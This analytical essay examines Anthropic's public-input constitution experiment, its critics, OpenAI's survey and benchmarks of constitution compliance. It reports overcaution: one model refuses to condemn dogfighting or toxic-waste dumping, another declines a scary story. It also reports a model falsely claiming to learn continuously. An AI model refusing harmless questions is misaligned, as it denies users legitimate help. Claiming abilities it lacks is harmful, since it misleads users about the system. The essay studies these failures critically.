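The Public and Standard models differed most clearly on BBQ, the test of social stereotypes that Anthropic had also used for Claude 2. The researchers ran the version in which the questions give too little information for a definite answer. The Public model had a lower bias score than the Standard model on all nine social dimensions, which include age, religion and disability, and a lower score than Claude Instant 1.2 on six. The largest improvements over the Standard model were for disability and physical appearance.

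Anthropic suggests that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability. This is plausible, but it can't explain the result for physical appearance, which neither constitution mentions. From the wording of the constitutions, one would expect the opposite result overall, because only the Standard constitution has a principle specifically about using fewer stereotypes.

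The public's principles on objectivity are a better explanation. One favours the response that is as unbiased and objective as possible, and another favours the response least likely to give information without high confidence in it. When a question doesn't contain enough information, both favour saying that the answer can't be determined, which is also the unbiased answer on BBQ. The Public model may have learned to be cautious about unsupported claims in general, and stereotyped less as a side effect. To test this, the researchers would need to report how the two models performed on questions where the context settles the answer, because an overcautious model would make more mistakes on them.

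The nine results are not independent, since they come from the same pair of models, so improvement on all nine dimensions is weaker evidence than it first appears. In its 2023 post, Anthropic described the difference in bias as "clear but small" and as the only difference its tests had found. The 2024 paper makes a stronger claim, presenting the result as confirmation that public participation can reduce bias without loss of performance. The earlier description seems fairer, given that there was only one training run with each constitution.

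### Why the Public model's opinions were less like the public's

The researchers also used OpinionQA, which is built from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, to test whether training on the public's principles would bring a model closer to one part of the political spectrum. For each of various groups, OpinionQA gives a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the model's answers resemble that group's.

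The Public model, trained on the public's principles, was less representative of the public's opinions than the Standard model. Its scores were two to three percentage points lower for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Both models gave answers slightly more like those of liberals than of conservatives, and the balance between political groups was about the same in each. Claude Instant 1.2 was a little more even.

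The researchers attribute the result to the Public model declining to answer more often, usually adding that it preferred not to give subjective opinions. Survey respondents normally choose an answer, so a model that declines is unlike them.

This is consistent, because the participants voted on how a chatbot should behave and were not asked to pass on their own views. Someone can feel strongly about gun control and still not want a chatbot to take a side. The Public constitution favours responses that reflect all sides and keep to facts over opinion, and a model that follows those principles will do badly on a test that rewards typical opinions. OpinionQA is useful for detecting a political slant, but a low score does not show that the model ignored what the public asked for.

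This explanation is incomplete, though. The Standard constitution also has a principle against implying that the assistant has opinions or preferences, so one might have expected the Standard model to decline just as often. Kundu and colleagues had also trained assistants without any principle on neutrality, and those assistants still avoided political opinions. A constitution can make a model more reticent, but it is hard to predict from the wording which constitution will do so most.

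### The two models' answers compared

Two of the researchers read both constitutions and wrote prompts intended to make the models disagree, looking for differences that the standard tests might miss. The 2024 paper includes 11 pairs of answers. Because the researchers picked the prompts and examples for their contrast, the pairs show what kinds of differences existed but not how common those differences were.

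Several pairs concern questions with a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model said no and explained the evidence. The Standard model replied that it did not have a view on "controversial claims". When asked whether climate change is real, both models first declined to judge, but the Public model then said that scientists overwhelmingly agree it is real and caused by people. Anthropic attributes this to the public's emphasis on objectivity, which leads the model to state scientific consensus but stay out of political arguments.

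The answers to moral questions are more surprising. The Public model answered that people should ban dogfights to the death because the fights are cruel. The Standard model apologised and replied that it did not feel comfortable giving advice about dogfighting. It also refused to answer whether companies should be allowed to dump toxic waste into rivers, or whether cutting in line at a grocery store should carry the death penalty. The Public model answered no to both and gave reasons.

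Several of the Standard model's replies are evasive in the way Constitutional AI was supposed to prevent. They avoid answering questions that have easy, harmless answers. In December 2022, Bai and colleagues had reported almost no evasion. Less than a year later, an assistant that Anthropic trained with the same method and the constitution it used for Claude would not condemn dogfighting. AI feedback alone was evidently not enough to prevent evasion. The Public model had the same training apart from its principles, so its fuller answers suggest that the choice of principles affects how evasive a model is.

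One possible cause is the Standard constitution's principles against a preachy or accusatory tone, which Anthropic had introduced to correct earlier models. An assistant can satisfy these principles by disapproving more politely or by declining to discuss the matter. According to the 2024 paper, the Public constitution puts less emphasis on avoiding such a tone, which may have made the Public model less deferential. Although the Public model was more willing to engage, human raters found it no more helpful than the Standard model and, if anything, slightly less harmless.

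The public's principles also caused problems. One favours the response that is "least scary", which led the Public model to refuse needlessly when a user asked for a very scary story about death. The Standard model began a story about a girl alone in her house.

Another principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". Asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to be continuously learning. The Standard model correctly explained that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new experiences. The participants presumably wanted an AI that improves. Training could not give the model that ability, but it could reward responses that sounded as if the model had it, even though other principles on the same list call for honesty.

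The researchers also asked the models about a principle found only in the Public constitution, which is against giving information without high confidence. They count the Public model's reply as agreement. The reply accepted that accuracy should be a high priority, but it also objected that withholding information "simply due to lower confidence" could limit transparency, which comes close to rejecting the principle. A model's statements about a principle are also poor evidence of whether it follows that principle. Anthropic acknowledges that the team had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

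## What the experiment shows about public control of principles

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project regard their experiment as a workable way for the public to direct how an AI model behaves. Critics regard it as a consultation, in which a company asked for advice but made the decisions itself. Neither side can show how closely the Public model followed the public's principles, because nobody measured it. Even a fully democratic list might therefore have had little effect on the model's behavior.

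### The case for a public constitution

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that Constitutional AI leaves more room than RLHF for democratic deliberation about a model's values, because people can read and dispute written principles.

In the 2024 paper, Anthropic and its partner also argue, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, that people who disagree about the right principles may still accept a set chosen by a fair procedure, one that gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. In the experiment, every participant could vote and submit statements.

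Participants had equal access but not equal influence, because the group-aware consensus score multiplies the agreement rates of the two opinion groups. If one group has half as many voters as the other, each of its members moves the score about twice as much.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* still warns of "a kind of rule by the majority", and the warning is fair, because the score protects only the groups that the clustering algorithm finds. Suppose 5% of the people in each group belong to a community that a principle would harm, and they all vote against it. If 90% of everyone else agrees, the agreement rate in each group is 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855, and the score is

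$$0.855 \times 0.855 \approx 0.731$$

The cut-off was 0.723, so the principle would go into the constitution against the unanimous opposition of the people it affects.

The Public model matched the Standard model on capability tests. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote, "We'd call this a success!", but it was more excited about the process than the model and called the work "necessarily imperfect".

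The 2024 paper also suggests that public participation could "potentially transcend partisan divides". The experiment is weak evidence for this, since the researchers concede that people who share a general principle may disagree about how a model should apply it.

### Consultation or control

The main published critic is Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), he argues that AI governance has a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to decide which principles govern AI behaviour. Publishing a constitution makes a company's intentions transparent, but it does not make the company accountable to the people the document affects.

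Abiri cites the 2023 experiment to criticize Anthropic. In his account, the company proved that the public could write a constitution and that the results were different and in some respects better, but then wrote its 2026 constitution without the public. He also describes the reported 50% overlap between the two lists as 50% divergence.

That figure doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A concept may be missing from the public's list because nobody submitted it, and participants never voted on most of Anthropic's principles.

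Abiri's main argument doesn't depend on the figure. Anthropic and its partner chose which public to ask, which platform to use, how many ideas to accept and how to word them. Anthropic alone decided what to do with the result.

The researchers had anticipated much of this. In the 2024 paper, they showed their decisions in a flowchart and acknowledged that selecting, merging and rewording statements gave them "researcher degrees of freedom". They tried to keep their own judgement out of these steps where they could, and they published the anonymised votes and their code, so a critic can rerun the selection with a different threshold. They make no strong claim, according to their ethics statement, to represent the will of the American public.

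These replies answer a charge of bias better than one of withholding control. Participants could not reject the edited list or make Anthropic use it. A second vote on the final 75 principles would have been fairly easy to run, since the researchers had already recruited the voters, and it would at least have shown whether people recognised the result as theirs.

Control over principles is also only part of control over a model. Anthropic's 2026 constitution covers its general-access models but not some specialised ones. Abiri describes a dispute in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and it relied on its contract because the constitution did not govern military deployments. A constitution written by the public with the same scope would have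 made no difference to that dispute. The 2024 paper acknowledges that it did not address public input into a company's organisational or governance decisions, and raises the concern that the work could distract from such input.

### One principle in Claude 3

Abiri writes that Anthropic's product arm ignored the evidence from the experiment and that the 2026 constitution incorporates "none of [the experiment's] lessons". The first claim is wrong about 2024. In the Claude 3 model card, published five months after the experiment, Anthropic states that it added a principle "informed by our public input process". The principle is that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Its wording closely follows that of the public's own principle.

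So members of the public changed the constitution of a commercial model by one principle out of 75. Anthropic chose that principle and did not explain the choice in the model card. It may have chosen it because disability was among the subjects on which the Public model's bias had fallen most. Anthropic did not report adding anything on objectivity, the subject on which the public's list differed most clearly from Anthropic's. Anthropic credits the new principle with lowering stereotype bias in Claude 3, but the card contains no comparison with a version trained without it.

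It is harder to tell whether anything from the experiment survives in the 2026 document. Anthropic says one of the document's principles is that Claude should draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal rigour, which resembles what the public wanted. But a company selling to customers of every political persuasion has its own reasons to adopt such a principle, and Anthropic has not traced it to the 2023 votes.

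### Who wrote the constitution of January 2026

Anthropic names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors of the new document, followed by Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Askell had helped with training and evaluation in the 2023 experiment, and Kaplan had supported and guided its authors, so the people writing the new document knew a public process was possible.

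Anthropic reports in its launch post that it sought feedback from various external experts and from earlier Claude models. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements. Two are Catholic clergy: a pastor in California with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, and an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology. Anthropic did not report a survey or a public vote.

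The new form would have made a vote difficult. People can accept or reject 275 short statements one at a time, but a long document that explains how to weigh considerations against each other is hard to split into items for a vote. Anthropic also says that it wrote the text mainly for Claude and "optimized for precision over accessibility". That weakens the argument from legibility, which depended on a constitution that most people could read in a few minutes.

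Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) described later talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which Anthropic hoped might inform the constitution. After participants in one session discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could call in the middle of a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude behaved badly much less often in several internal tests, although the researchers had not yet separated the effect of the reminder from the effect of pausing. These talks draw on deeper knowledge than an online vote, but Anthropic still picks the groups and decides which ideas to try.

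### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI came closer to repeating the 2023 experiment. Its equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States.

Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each, and explained the ranking. Participants didn't write or vote on rules. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Where people and the model disagreed, researchers or another automated process looked for a change to the Model Spec that would bring the rankings closer together.

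This method fixes one weakness of the 2023 experiment, because people judged actual responses instead of general statements. They agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so people who agree on principles like honesty and fairness can evidently still disagree about specific responses.

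Some of the 80% agreement could come from the ranking model's earlier training and not from the text of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document.

OpenAI's survey could affect a commercial product more directly than Anthropic's experiment, because OpenAI was seeking amendments to its Model Spec, which was already in use. It adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest after an internal review that also considered safety policy and product plans. Changes were less likely to be adopted the higher they ranked in the Model Spec's order of authority. OpenAI did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it admits that a process with so many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy".

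This kind of review is defensible. As OpenAI points out, people judging single conversations may not consider risks that appear only at scale, such as mass political persuasion. But it also means that the survey, like the experiment, gave the public influence but not the power to decide.

### Could public institutions decide?

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes an alternative that would give the public that power. Citizens would help draft the principles and would ratify them. AI courts would interpret the principles in particular cases and build up case law, and people harmed by a system would have somewhere to seek redress.

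The courts address a problem that better voting would not solve. Under the 2023 method, nobody could appeal against how the feedback model applied a word like "harmful". *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) also notes that no independent body settles disputes over what an AI constitution means, and that these documents, unlike legal constitutions, do not come from a democratic process.

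McMullan and Frazier also describe a serious obstacle in the United States. They argue that the First Amendment protects much of an AI constitution as the expression of the people who write it. A law dictating which political values the document must contain would probably be unconstitutional, and the same reasoning would count against a law forcing companies to adopt a text written by the public. Few legal scholars have yet examined the question directly. McMullan and Frazier argue that the government could still require companies to publish their constitutions, regulate what AI systems do, and refuse to buy models whose constitutions do not meet its specifications.

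Under a proposal published by Tech Policy Press, a randomly selected council of citizens would choose a small set of model constitutions, and a company would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. This would give the public a real decision without compelling anyone to publish a particular text. However, the proposal relies on the government wanting the same limits as the council. In the dispute of February 2026, the government wanted fewer limits than the company selling to it.

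### Measuring whether a model follows its constitution

All these proposals assume that changing the text changes the model in the intended way. The 2024 paper called for a direct measure of this, and several groups have since tried to build one.

*C3AI* tested individual principles by fine-tuning a small Llama 3 model on 11,230 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data, using Claude's 58 principles to choose between responses. The trained model and the original then answered 300 new prompts. For each principle, another copy of Llama 3 picked the answer that better fit the principle. If training had no effect, it should pick the trained model's answer about half the time.

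On average, the model won 45.5% of the comparisons. It did best on a principle against aggression (63%) and the one on medical advice (62%), and worst on one about ethical sensitivity (23%). Yet the same model had become clearly safer on standard tests, with its score rising from 45% to 58% for resisting jailbreaks and from 49% to 70% for handling misuse. A model can therefore improve on ordinary safety tests while, by this judge's assessment, fitting most of its principles no better than before, or even worse.

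*C3AI* concluded that the trained models did well on principles about what to avoid and struggled with those about what to encourage. This would be a problem for the Public constitution, which mostly encourages good qualities. The pattern is inconsistent, though, since the lowest-scoring principle was phrased as something to avoid. The result also may not apply to Anthropic's models, because the researchers used a much smaller model and left out the revision stage.

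In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) audited commercial models. They divided Claude's 2023 constitution into 49 statements, had GPT-4.1 write 20 test prompts for each, and asked AI judges whether the responses complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied 84% of the time on average. When each company's own models judged the responses, Anthropic's models scored 82% on Anthropic's document and OpenAI's scored 76% on OpenAI's.

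The researchers chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad responses, so the 84% does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. They developed those prompts against GPT-4.1, which may have made the test harder for OpenAI's models than for Claude. The judges also sometimes applied rules too literally. For example, the Model Spec told models to give only generic advice in an emergency, and the judges marked down responses that explained how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the judges and the wording of the rule. Principles drafted by voting on short sentences could have similar wording problems.

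A high score also doesn't prove that a constitution caused the behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a test whose correct answers come from a written constitution. An open Qwen model answered 94% of a sample correctly without seeing the constitution and 98% when given it, so most of the answers were evidently what any well-trained assistant would give.

*BMMS* (2026) deals with this by testing models on other companies' documents as well as their own. Every model scored higher on Claude's constitution than on the Model Spec, including models from companies that wrote neither, so Claude's constitution was easier to satisfy. Two Claude models broke the Model Spec's firmest rules about 19% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o broke them 1.9 times as often. GPT-4o predates the version of the Model Spec used in the test, but the newer GPT-5.5 also broke these rules more often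 than two models from outside OpenAI.

The same design would suit the 2023 experiment. Let $P_{\text{pub}}$ and $P_{\text{std}}$ be the Public model's scores on the Public and Standard constitutions, and $S_{\text{pub}}$ and $S_{\text{std}}$ the Standard model's scores on the same two lists. The effect of training on one list instead of the other is

$$D = (P_{\text{pub}} - S_{\text{pub}}) - (P_{\text{std}} - S_{\text{std}})$$

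Suppose the Public model scores 80% on the Public constitution and 82% on the Standard one, while the Standard model scores 74% and 84%. The Public model then leads by 6 points on the Public constitution and trails by 2 on the Standard one, so $D$ is 6 − (−2), or 8 points. Each model does better than the other on the constitution it was trained on. Comparing only those two scores, 80% against 84%, would make the Public model look less faithful, when the Public constitution is just harder to satisfy.

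As *BMMS* points out, a measure like this shows whether a model favours its own document, but not whether the model follows that document. If all four scores were 30 points lower, $D$ would still be 8, even though both models would break their own principles almost half the time. Anyone testing public control would need the four scores as well as $D$, and would need to show the models' answers to the voters, since a model could follow all 75 principles as written and still not behave as the voters intended.
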